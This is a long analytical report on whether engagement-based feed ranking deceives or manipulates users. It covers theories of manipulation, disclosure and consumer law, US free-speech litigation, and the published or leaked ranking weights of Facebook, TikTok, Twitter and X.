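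Klenk also considers the person affected, and argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. On this view, Othello would have been no less a victim if Iago had been a robot. This account explains how a viewer can be wronged without a villain. But it cannot show that autoplay wrongs anyone, because applying it requires having already decided that the viewer suffered an injustice.

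Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that manipulation requires intention. Their example is yawning, which is contagious and bypasses reason, yet someone who yawns by accident has not manipulated the people who yawn in return. They attribute the intention to the company, so they do not need to show that anyone intended a particular recommendation. A company builds its site to make money and uses it as a tool, much as an advertiser uses a billboard.

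This seems the simpler way to deal with most commercial recommenders. The video app's operator wanted longer viewing and set a system to get it by whatever means worked. Functions matter mainly before the operator finds out what its system is doing, because after that the operator is choosing to leave the tactic in place.

### Whether every seller manipulates

The main criticism of the indifference account is that it counts too many things as manipulation. Sellers rarely try to show buyers whether they have good reason to buy, so a shop that plays cheerful music to lift sales would be manipulating its customers. Klenk accepts that very many economic transactions count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. Parents often manipulate young children and may be right to. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case against the video app. If most selling is manipulative,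 critics of the app also need an argument about which manipulation is wrong.

Nys and Engelen try to provide one. They quote Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's, brewer's and baker's regard for their own interest, not from their benevolence. Such trade respects autonomy as long as each side knows what it wants and can walk away. But customers often have no fixed preferences, and a company that designs the place where they choose can shape what they come to want. Nys and Engelen describe three possible results:

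- The design may undermine autonomy, as when a gambling site tempts people who wish they could stop.
- It may leave autonomy intact. If Netflix gets people to binge on a new series, they write, claiming not to have wanted it is "a rather poor excuse", because giving in shows something about what those people care about.
- It may even promote autonomy, as when a fitness app helps people to take the exercise they had planned.

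They fault the company in all three for caring about its users' autonomy only as far as doing so is profitable, and they think that attitude is wrong even when it does no damage.

The second result is a problem for anyone who thinks autoplay is plainly wrong. If viewers who stay up late are doing something they care about, the remaining complaint is about the company's attitude, and people deal with self-interested companies every day. The complaint is much stronger on behalf of someone who wants to be rid of the desire the app keeps arousing. Experiments would be needed to find out how many viewers are in that position. Nys and Engelen add that many small changes can gradually lead people far from their original commitments, for instance into conspiracy theories, even if no single recommendation does.

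### Using a disclosure to manipulate

If indifference is the mark of manipulation, even an honest disclosure can be manipulative. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, develops this idea from Hao Wang's argument about the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score. Wang argues that borrowers who learn the rules come to see them as natural standards of responsible behaviour and stop asking whether the system is fair, which suits the lenders.

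Klenk doubts that this exploits a weakness, since following norms is an ordinary part of human life. Withholding information from borrowers would not make an unfair system any easier to challenge, either. For Klenk, the fault lies in a company's reason for disclosing things the way it does. A company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it chose a video to win favour, but not if it chose one because videos help people to understand.

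The operator of the video app might test four versions of its notice and keep the one after which people watch longest. Perhaps that is the frank version, because it makes the company seem trustworthy. The notice would be true, so the deception view would give no grounds for objecting to it, but the operator would have chosen it for the same reason it chooses clips, which is to keep people watching.

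This seems right about the four notices, but Klenk's account also covers companies that publish information simply to comply with a regulation, which is harder to accept. A clear and accurate notice is just as useful to readers if the company published it only because the law required it. Motives still matter to lawmakers in practice, because a company with no wish to inform people will look for wording that satisfies the rule and changes nothing.

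Motives are also hard to establish in a company, where many people contribute to each decision and most have several aims. Klenk leaves open whose motives count. Under a tentative test, the wish to reveal reasons need not be the only or main motive, but it must be robust enough that the company would have chosen the same method in a range of other circumstances. An investigator could compare the methods a company used with those it had available, which for the video app would mean examining the records of its experiments.

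### Why everyone is vulnerable

Consumer law has usually assumed that most adults can look after themselves. The EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, normally judges a practice by how it would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It makes an exception for groups made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity.

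In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) argue that this division no longer works, because almost everyone is potentially vulnerable online. They distinguish vulnerabilities that have taken effect from those that could. All fertile women could suffer life-threatening complications in childbirth, but whether a pregnant woman is in danger depends on her health, her circumstances and the care she can get. Similarly, everyone has some weakness that a digital service could discover, such as being easily swayed by what friends have done or by which button stands out.

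A service can discover these weaknesses because it records what people do, can change its design at any time, and can test different versions on different users. Helberger and colleagues argue that a company makes its customers vulnerable by holding profiles of what persuades them, even if it has not yet used those profiles. In their account, some people are still more vulnerable than others, and those who understand the technology run less risk. They also report the criticism that calling everyone vulnerable can obscure the needs of those who most need protection.

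If they are right, a notice has the further weakness that it stays the same while the system adapts. Once the video app posts its notice, its recommender learns from people who have seen it and finds whatever keeps them watching. In *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, a position paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) conclude that disclosure, consent and individual vigilance cannot counter manipulation built into a system. They want the law to make companies responsible for fair design so that users do not have to protect themselves.

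"Cannot" is too strong, since some people read a warning and close the app. The structural argument shows that operators are well placed to exploit their users, but not how often they do it or how well it works. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

### Banning designs

If disclosure is not enough, the obvious alternative is to forbid the design. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat propose two lists for the EU's Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law still in preparation when they wrote. A block list would ban some practices, such as cancellation procedures that wear people down. A grey list would cover features that do harm through their intensity or scale, such as notifications and recommendations that a company constantly adjusts to lengthen use, and the law would presume these features unfair unless the company could justify them.

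In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace addictive and deceptive designs to a common conflict between providers, who want users' time, attention and money, and users, who have an interest in running their own lives. They call for a ban on designs that structurally subject users to the provider's interests at the expense of their autonomy. They would also make companies prove that their designs are fair, since evidence of unfairness may be hidden inside the service.

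Such a ban could apply to the video app despite its notice. Its limits would be hard to set, because nearly every commercial design serves the company that pays for it, and a court would have to decide when this amounts to subjection.

### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to regulate the relationship between company and user. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit. As Khan and Pozen (2019) explain in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users duties similar to the special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their patients and clients. The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty that would forbid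 companies to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

A duty of loyalty is stricter than a duty of candour. A financial adviser who has only a duty of candour may recommend a bad fund after disclosing the commission, but one who has a duty of loyalty may not recommend it at all. Similarly, the video app's notice would satisfy a duty of candour, but it would not excuse the operator if keeping people watching was bad for them.

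A group of Democratic senators soon introduced a bill based on the idea, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared to endorse it in an interview, according to Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. His apparent approval fits one of Khan and Pozen's worries, which is that the model encourages complacency about the power of platforms and leads people to give up too early on stronger regulation.

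LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, which defends Balkin's model, quotes their central objection that the model could solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms. They argue that doing even this much would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, undermine basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. The directors of a company funded by advertising would have to serve both its shareholders, who gain when users stay longer, and its users, who may not benefit from staying longer.

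Defenders have a fairly easy answer to the point about shareholders. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so if a statute gives users a right to loyalty, directors must respect it. Asset management companies also have shareholders, and they already owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

The conflict with the business model is harder to answer. A lawyer earns a fee for serving the client, whereas the video app earns money from the hours viewers spend on it. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid the operator to maximise viewing time wherever that harmed viewers, and the company might need another source of revenue. A lenient duty would forbid only gross betrayals, such as selling advertisers access to people at their lowest moments, and would still allow autoplay. Under either version, a court would have to decide what is in viewers' interests. The company's records of viewing time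 would not show whether someone who watches clips until two in the morning is losing sleep they badly want or enjoying the only free hours of their day.

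## The view that engagement ranking is an ordinary service and openly known

Platforms, their trade associations and some legal scholars reject the charges of deception and manipulation. In their view, a feed ranked by predicted engagement gives people what they want, and its users know roughly how it makes money. They argue that ranking posts this way wrongs nobody, just as a newspaper wrongs nobody by putting its liveliest story on the front page. In the United States, they add that ranking is free speech, which would limit how far the law could restrict it even if the critics were right.

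### Behaviour as evidence of what people want

Someone who watches a cooking video to the end could have closed it after three seconds and done something else, which suggests that they wanted to see it. Economists call a preference inferred from such choices a revealed preference. Many trust it more than survey answers, because people can tell a researcher that they love documentaries without having to watch any.

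The largest platforms describe their systems in these terms. Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, and the judge's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) quotes their filings. A YouTube vice president said the site's recommender was "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". A declaration for Meta listed what its models predict, including whether a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video. The platforms regard these descriptions as consistent because people show satisfaction by liking, commenting and watching to the end.

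The legal scholar Clay Calvert makes the same argument for teenagers. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), he writes that personalised feeds bring minors lawful material that they want, if the companies' predictions are accurate, "but California says it knows better".

Critics can reply that a choice shows only what someone preferred among the available options, and that the operator of a feed picks those options. A viewer who lets another clip run at one in the morning may still wish for an app that made it easier to go to bed. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps only if the measure is good. Measuring whether people come back, for example, would count addicted smokers as satisfied customers.

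The argument also cannot justify a ranking bonus that an advertiser has bought, because the bonus is not evidence of what the user wants. It can justify giving weight to predicted likes and viewing time, but whether it does depends largely on how often people's behaviour in a feed differs from what they would choose on reflection, which experiments can measure.

### What everybody knows about free services

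Instagram is free to use, and most adults understand that commercial television is free because advertisers pay to reach the audience. If users already know that a feed is meant to hold their attention, the operator has not given them a false belief.

American judges write as if engagement ranking were common knowledge. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a ruling of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, Nelson (2025) remarks in passing that websites show people what they engage with to keep them on the site as long as possible. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court (2024) told readers who already knew Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage to skip its description of them.

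But people can know that a business wants their money without knowing what it does to get it. Trivago's visitors presumably realised that the site made money somehow, yet the Australian court found that it misled them about the green price. Similarly, someone may know that a social network sells advertising and never suspect that advertisers' unmarked posts get a boost in the ranking. Common knowledge is therefore a much better defence of ranking for engagement than of selling places in the ranking.

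The companies' filings in California make this view harder to defend. TikTok said that its feeds convey the message "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining", and Meta and YouTube described similar messages. The companies also argued that their employees exercise judgment, for example when they set the algorithm to maximise engagement. If users receive the message but nobody tells them that the algorithm maximises engagement, they are in roughly the position that the deception view describes. The companies can answer that the most engaging posts are the interesting ones, but that answer again relies on revealed preference. Surveys can measure how many users know what a ranking maximises and who pays to influence it.

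### Explanations that platforms already publish

Operators can also point out that they have published a good deal about ranking. LinkedIn's engineers have named the actions their feed optimises for, and Instagram's have described the weighted sum that theirs uses. Facebook and YouTube publish long rules on what they remove or demote. Operators can argue that users are able to look this up, and that a company is no more to blame when they don't than a washing machine maker is when customers don't read the manual.

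However, these documents mostly reach people who already know what to look for, and an engineering paper is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a feed. Rules about hate speech explain what a platform demotes but not what it promotes. An explanation can also list dozens of signals, such as the accounts a user follows and the videos they have finished, without disclosing the goal they serve. The Australian court found that Trivago's site misled visitors despite the company's own note about payments.

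Published explanations therefore support the platforms' case only if they mention every important purpose of the ranking and give readers a more accurate idea of it. Researchers can test the first condition by comparing the explanations with internal documents, and the second by questioning readers.

### Secret weights and spam

Operators rarely publish the exact weights in their scoring formulas, because rivals could then copy the results of years of costly experiments for free. Publishing the weights would also help people who want to push junk up the feed.

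The invented recommender gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, so a junk post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. Suppose its author has time for one trick, which will raise one of these chances by four percentage points. A trick that attracts likes raises the score to 0.19. Adding "Comment YES if you love your mother" raises it to 0.55, which beats honest posts that score 0.30 and 0.45. An author who knows the weights will choose the second trick. When enough people do this, comments stop indicating interest and the feed gets worse for everyone.

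Preventing spam is a good reason to keep the ranking system's numbers private, but a much weaker reason to hide its purposes. A spammer learns very little from "We order posts by how likely you are to react to them." Announcing that advertisers get a higher place would help only those who buy advertising, which the operator already wants people to do. Secrecy is also an imperfect defence, since a determined spammer can post a hundred versions of a message and see which one spreads.

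The weights in a ranking formula are not always easy to separate from its purpose. If an operator gives comments a high weight because quarrels keep people on the site, the weight is the best evidence of that purpose. An operator could still show its formula to a regulator or a court without publishing it. The remaining dispute is about how much detail users and auditors need to recognise a hidden purpose, and whether operators can provide it without helping spammers.

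### Whether existing consumer law is enough

In Europe, the industry's main objection to new rules is that they repeat existing ones. Trade associations made this objection to the Digital Fairness Act well before the European Commission proposed the law in November 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Addicted to the algorithm* (2026), a critical account of the lobbying, describes two associations' positions. The European Tech Alliance, which represents companies such as Spotify, Booking and Trivago, complained that the Commission's review of consumer law had ignored the effect of newer laws, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. DigitalEurope, whose members include Meta and TikTok, blamed the problems on "inconsistent and insufficient enforcement" of existing law.

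Some outside analysts partly agree. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an article arguing that EU laws on unfair selling, consumer rights, data protection, audiovisual media and online platforms already cover many of these practices, at least in part. Another law covering the same practices would require companies to work out how the laws fit together, and might not benefit users.

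The Trivago case supports the industry here, because Australia penalised a hidden ranking practice under a general ban on misleading consumers. But the penalty came four years after the regulator sued. The ban worked because Trivago had given a false impression about price, so it would be of little use against an app that openly kept people watching longer than they meant to. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, the test is whether a practice distorts a consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to buy. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission considered broadening that term to deal with addictive design, which suggests officials saw a gap.

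Companies also dispute how far existing law reaches. In 2023, attorneys general from across the United States sued Meta, alleging that it had designed features that drive excessive use by children. Meta appealed, citing Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in August 2026, days before the trial was due to start, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Regulators can hardly rely on existing law until courts have settled what it covers. The enforcement record so far is the best guide to whether that law could be adequate.

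### Ranking as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government from abridging freedom of speech, may prevent a state from acting against a feed's hidden purpose even if that purpose is harmful. The platforms argue that choosing and arranging other people's words in a feed is itself expression, as it is when an editor fills an opinion page. If they are right, a law that changes the feed or makes the company describe it would restrict or compel speech and need a strong justification.

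How strong a justification the state needs for regulating speech depends on the type of law. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets speech for its content, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that applies regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, under which a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech can be enough. The test that is easiest for the state to meet comes from a 1985 case, *Zauderer*. It applies when a state requires businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and the requirement only has to be reasonably related to an aim such as preventing deception.

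*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both laws in full. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. The majority also explained that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they use their published standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, even though they let most posts through. It said Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions.

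In *Moody*, the Court left open the First Amendment status of a feed that ranks purely by engagement. The majority said in a footnote that it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm carries out a human editorial choice when it deletes posts promoting a political candidate because people at the company have decided to exclude them. She thought the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like.

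### Requiring platforms to explain themselves

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their moderation. The reports had to include whether a company's terms defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and several other categories, and how the company had dealt with posts in each. The lower court had applied the lenient *Zauderer* test. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny instead, reasoning that the reports were not advertisements and would force every company to reveal its opinions on contentious issues. It held that these parts of the law would probably fail.

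The court did not decide whether a state could require companies to disclose their terms and describe how they enforce them under a law that did not single out particular categories of content. It also suggested milder alternatives, such as making a company disclose whether it moderates certain categories without having to define them (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*).

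The ruling probably allows the kind of notice required under the deception view. "Companies that advertise with us get a higher place" is a factual statement about the service and expresses no opinion on hate speech. The court accepted that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech, and it had previously treated warnings on retail products as commercial speech. Even so, *Zauderer* may not remain good law, since Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Moody* that the Supreme Court should reconsider it.

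A warning that a feed is harmful would be harder to defend than a disclosure of who pays for placement, because the harm is disputed. NetChoice sued New York in November 2026 over a law requiring warning messages on websites. In the association's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) calls the messages "state-scripted" and accuses the state of using services as its mouthpieces.

### California's restriction on feeds for minors

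California's law goes beyond disclosure by barring platforms from giving minors most personalised feeds without a parent's consent. NetChoice challenged it and mostly lost in the 2025 ruling. Judge Nelson's opinion places algorithms on a spectrum. An algorithm that promotes a platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, while one that merely reflects "users' revealed preferences" probably is not. Placing a feed on that spectrum requires evidence about how it works, so NetChoice could not sue on its members' behalf. NetChoice had also not shown that the law was unconstitutional across enough of the internet for the court to strike it down entirely.

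The court did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, so like counts currently have firmer legal protection than the ranking of posts. The court held that a like count is speech with a particular content, and that California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, with evidence about their own systems. Meta (2025) claimed in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect all its feeds. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the rules on personalised feeds. He accepted that moderation expresses a view, since employees who ban nudity have decided that it does not belong on the platform. But he reasoned that nobody at the company decides that a particular user should see cat videos. The company decides to show whatever will interest the user, and a prediction from past behaviour determines what that is. Davila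 called the result a "mirror" of users' interests. He also noted that minors could still search for anything they wanted.

Critics find this distinction artificial. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the idea that blocking a post is protected speech but recommending one is not. Calvert argues that programmers seem to make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what will interest them, and that real feeds mix such choices with moral judgments. The Supreme Court has said that platforms write algorithms to prefer content they consider trustworthy, which supports the second point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, separately objects that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment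 Rights*).

Critics of the platforms can reply that the companies' arguments are in tension. The companies defend engagement ranking as a service by saying that it gives people what their behaviour shows they want, and to defend it as speech they have to say that it expresses their own judgment. An editor can do both at once by choosing stories that readers will like. But the more closely a feed follows its users' behaviour, the less of the company's judgment it contains to protect.

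Platforms that win the argument that their recommendations are speech could also lose legal protection, because Section 230 protects them when they publish other people's posts but not when they speak for themselves. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* warns that some judges now see *Moody* as a reason to remove that protection from personalised feeds. In a case about videos of a dangerous dare called the blackout challenge, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, treated recommendations as TikTok's own choices. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* quotes the court's finding that the algorithm does not rely solely on what users do online. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest disagrees and places TikTok's system squarely within the category that *Moody* left open, algorithms that do rely solely on what users do online. These descriptions can't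 both be right, and only evidence about how TikTok ranks videos can settle which one is.

Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he wrote that further facts might change the outcome. Later in August, he refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend them, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

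Other rulings in 2026 also went against the industry. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026) reports that in March the Ninth Circuit lifted much of an injunction against a California law on how platforms use children's data. In June, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors on social media, a decision Masnick and Gellis attribute to moral panic. Moderation has kept more of its legal protection. Masnick reports that the trial judge considering the Florida law from *Moody* again treated moderation as protected speech, though the case must still go to trial.

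### The questions of fact

The platforms' case depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Do rankings serve purposes that operators' explanations leave out?
2. Do people, on reflection, want what their clicks and viewing time lead a feed to show them?
3. How many users know what a ranking maximises and who pays to influence it, and do published explanations improve their understanding?
4. How much detail do users and auditors need in order to recognise a hidden purpose, and can operators provide it without helping spammers?
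5. Have regulators been able to deal with deceptive or addictive ranking under the laws they already have?
6. Does a given feed respond only to what users do, or does it also apply the operator's own judgments about content?

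## Do rankings serve purposes that users are not told about?

Rankings sometimes serve purposes that users are not told about. In most documented cases, the company disclosed part of a ranking's purpose, usually describing what it would do for users and leaving out what the company wanted from it. Outsiders learned the rest from leaks and lawsuits or, in the case of Twitter and its successor X, from code the company published. Several of these systems have since changed, so the older cases are better evidence of what operators have been willing to do than of how their feeds work now.

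### Facebook's points for interactions

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's News Feed teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", chiefly with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 point to another reason. In late 2017, users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, as Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December, the company quickly planned a ranking metric that gave each kind of interaction a number of points. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the values from the Wall Street Journal:

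- A like was worth 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5.
- A significant comment, a message, a reshare or an RSVP was worth 30.

Facebook gave ten significant comments the same weight as 300 likes. It then applied multipliers that depended on how the people involved were connected, for example whether they belonged to the same group.

From 2017, the company's algorithm treated emoji reactions as five times more valuable than likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). "Angry" counted for as much as "love", whatever the person clicking it meant. Someone who used the angry face to protest against a conspiracy theory therefore helped to spread it, which is close to the opposite of what most people would have intended.

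Facebook's own researchers found in 2018 that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that the company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to the same article, Facebook weighted live video up to 600 times more heavily than other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook then capped the multiplier at 60.

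Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted by Canal Meio, replied that the company had tested several versions of the system before launch and done significant research, and that its aim was to improve people's experience. That may well be true, and Facebook could also have wanted to reverse a fall in engagement. Zuckerberg's prediction about time is compatible with that motive, because people can spend fewer minutes on a site and still comment more.

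In 2018, Facebook users could have learned that posts which started conversations would rank higher, but not that falling engagement had prompted the change or that an angry reaction counted as much as five likes. Leaving out the weight of the angry reaction seems the more serious omission, because users who knew about it could have stopped clicking it.

Those point values are no longer current. Instagram's engineers still describe a weighted sum of predicted actions in their 2026 paper, but Meta is also changing the models that feed into such sums. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on merging large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with the recommenders for Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Bekavac and Mayer, *A Code-Level Audit of X*, 2026).

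### TikTok's internal formula

In a June 2020 blog post, TikTok listed the signals that its For You feed used to recommend videos, such as the videos a person had liked or shared, captions and sounds, and language settings. It said that finishing a long video counted for more than living in the same country as its creator.

The following year, Ben Smith, a New York Times columnist, obtained "TikTok Algo 101", a document that engineers in Beijing had written for the company's nontechnical staff. According to Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind*, it listed four main goals for the algorithm: "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value," and "platform value." *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) quotes a passage in which the "ultimate goal" was to have more people using the app each day, by getting users to come back and to stay longer each time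 they opened it.

The document also contained a scoring formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Smith's report did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers the likely reading that P and E are predictions, as in the general formula for a feed, and the V terms are the weights. The document did not give the weights' values. According to Gizmodo, it described the equation as "highly simplified".

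TikTok's spokeswoman, Hilary McQuaide, confirmed that the document was authentic. *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* cites a Protocol story reporting that the document had already circulated publicly for a year under a different name.

Carrigan found the formula "incredibly familiar", and it does look much like those of other platforms. The document is more interesting for the goals it states. TikTok's 2020 blog post described the signals fairly but told users little about what the company was trying to achieve with them. A careful reader would have learned that finishing a video affected recommendations, but not that the company aimed to lengthen sessions.

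The formula describes TikTok as it was in 2021. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over the app's American operations and said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, so the feed in the United States may now differ from the feed elsewhere.

### The weights that Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its For You feed. In an accompanying post, quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the company said it aimed to deliver "the best of what’s happening in the world right now". Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

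The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan read the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard system for predicting engagement. The most informative part was not in the code at all. Twitter changed its weights too often to keep them there, so it published them separately, and it had already revised them once when Narayanan wrote. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* list these values among others:

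| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author engages with | 75 |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a user might see either of two posts. Post A is a photograph of a sunset, and the model gives this user a 20% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Post B claims that people who put milk in first can't make tea. The model gives a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Leaving out all the other actions, the scores are:

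Post A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.1675

Post B: 0.5 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.295

Post B ranks well above Post A because its extra replies outweigh its smaller number of likes. If 1,000 people like this user saw each post, Post A, the photograph, would get about 200 likes and 5 replies, while Post B, the remark about tea, would get about 50 likes and 20 replies. Post B would still rank higher if its chance of a reply were 1.1% instead of 2%.

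Replies are much rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to have any influence on the total. A high weight on replies therefore does not by itself show that Twitter wanted to start arguments. In Post A, the like adds more to the score than the reply does, even though the reply has a higher weight. But Twitter could have chosen a weight of 5 or 50, and its choice determined how far a post that provokes people could rank above one that pleases them. Users could not tell from the phrase "the best of what's happening" what Twitter had chosen.

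Narayanan thought some of the choices in the formula were good for users. It gave a high negative weight to the chance that someone would click "not interested", and it did not seem to reward lingering over a post. Rewarding lingering can promote posts that people stare at but would never endorse.

### Reach for paying subscribers

The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of posts by people who paid for Twitter Blue, the subscription that came with a blue checkmark. The multiplier was 4 for viewers who followed the author and 2 for everyone else. If the author of the sunset photograph had been a subscriber whom the user did not follow, Post A would have scored 0.335 and ranked above the remark about tea.

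Twitter had disclosed some of this. Its page for Twitter Blue advertised that subscribers' replies would get priority, but did not mention the boost to their ordinary posts, which Narayanan considered much more significant. He also cautioned that doubling a post's score does not double the number of people who see it, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts. *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), observes that people more or less knew about the boost from Musk's announcement of the subscription. Readers of the feed were told less than subscribers. They could see a checkmark, which until recently had meant that Twitter had verified the author's identity, but nothing showed them that the author's payment had helped to put the post in front of them.

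Bekavac and Mayer compared the successive releases of the code and found that the explicit multipliers for subscribers had been removed, or no longer ran, in the version that X (formerly Twitter) published in September 2025. But X passed each author's subscriber status to the model that predicts engagement, so payment could still have raised or lowered a post's score by an amount that the code did not reveal. A service that X used for push notifications also put subscribers' posts first by default.

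The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it considered the platform's checkmark deceptive, but the decision did not concern ranking. The European consumer organisation BEUC has argued that posts boosted by a subscription may need an advertising label.

### What X's releases in 2026 show and omit

The September 2025 release of X's code listed 30 ranking weights, all set to zero, because X kept the real values elsewhere. Readers could therefore see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 such gaps, where the running system depended on something missing from the public code.

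The release also revealed a labelling feature that few users can have known about. When it was switched on, Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI, labelled each post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X used the label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. But the system could record how many posts of each leaning it had served to each viewer, though this logging was off by default.

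In January 2026, X replaced this code with a new system that ranks posts using a model based on Grok. Musk promised an update every four weeks and called the algorithm "dumb", according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that this release again appeared to lack the weights. The institute's researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that the new design made bias harder to see. An owner who wants a feed to favour angry political content no longer has to write that preference into the code, because a model trained on likes and replies will learn that angry posts get responses. This argument explains how such a slant could arise without an instruction, but it is not evidence that Musk intended one.

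In May, X (2026) released a version of the system that outsiders could run from end to end. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matched it.

The August release finally included the weights. In an interview in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, predicted that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was releasing. X also introduced a page where people who post often can download a file showing whether its systems have labeled their account or posts.

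*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the August version, in which the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has a weight of 5, copying the post's link has 20, and reporting the post has −234. With these weights, the sunset and the remark about tea would both score 0.125.

The weights have kept changing since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 by about the start of December. If the basic weight for a reply was still 5, the sunset post would now rank higher, with a score of about 0.167 against 0.135. Someone whose tastes hadn't changed could therefore have seen the two posts in one order in 2023 and the opposite order in 2026. The comparison is rough because each system makes its own predictions and counts many other actions.

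Mick reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. However, only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, and measured in likes, the penalty had shrunk from about 86 to 79.

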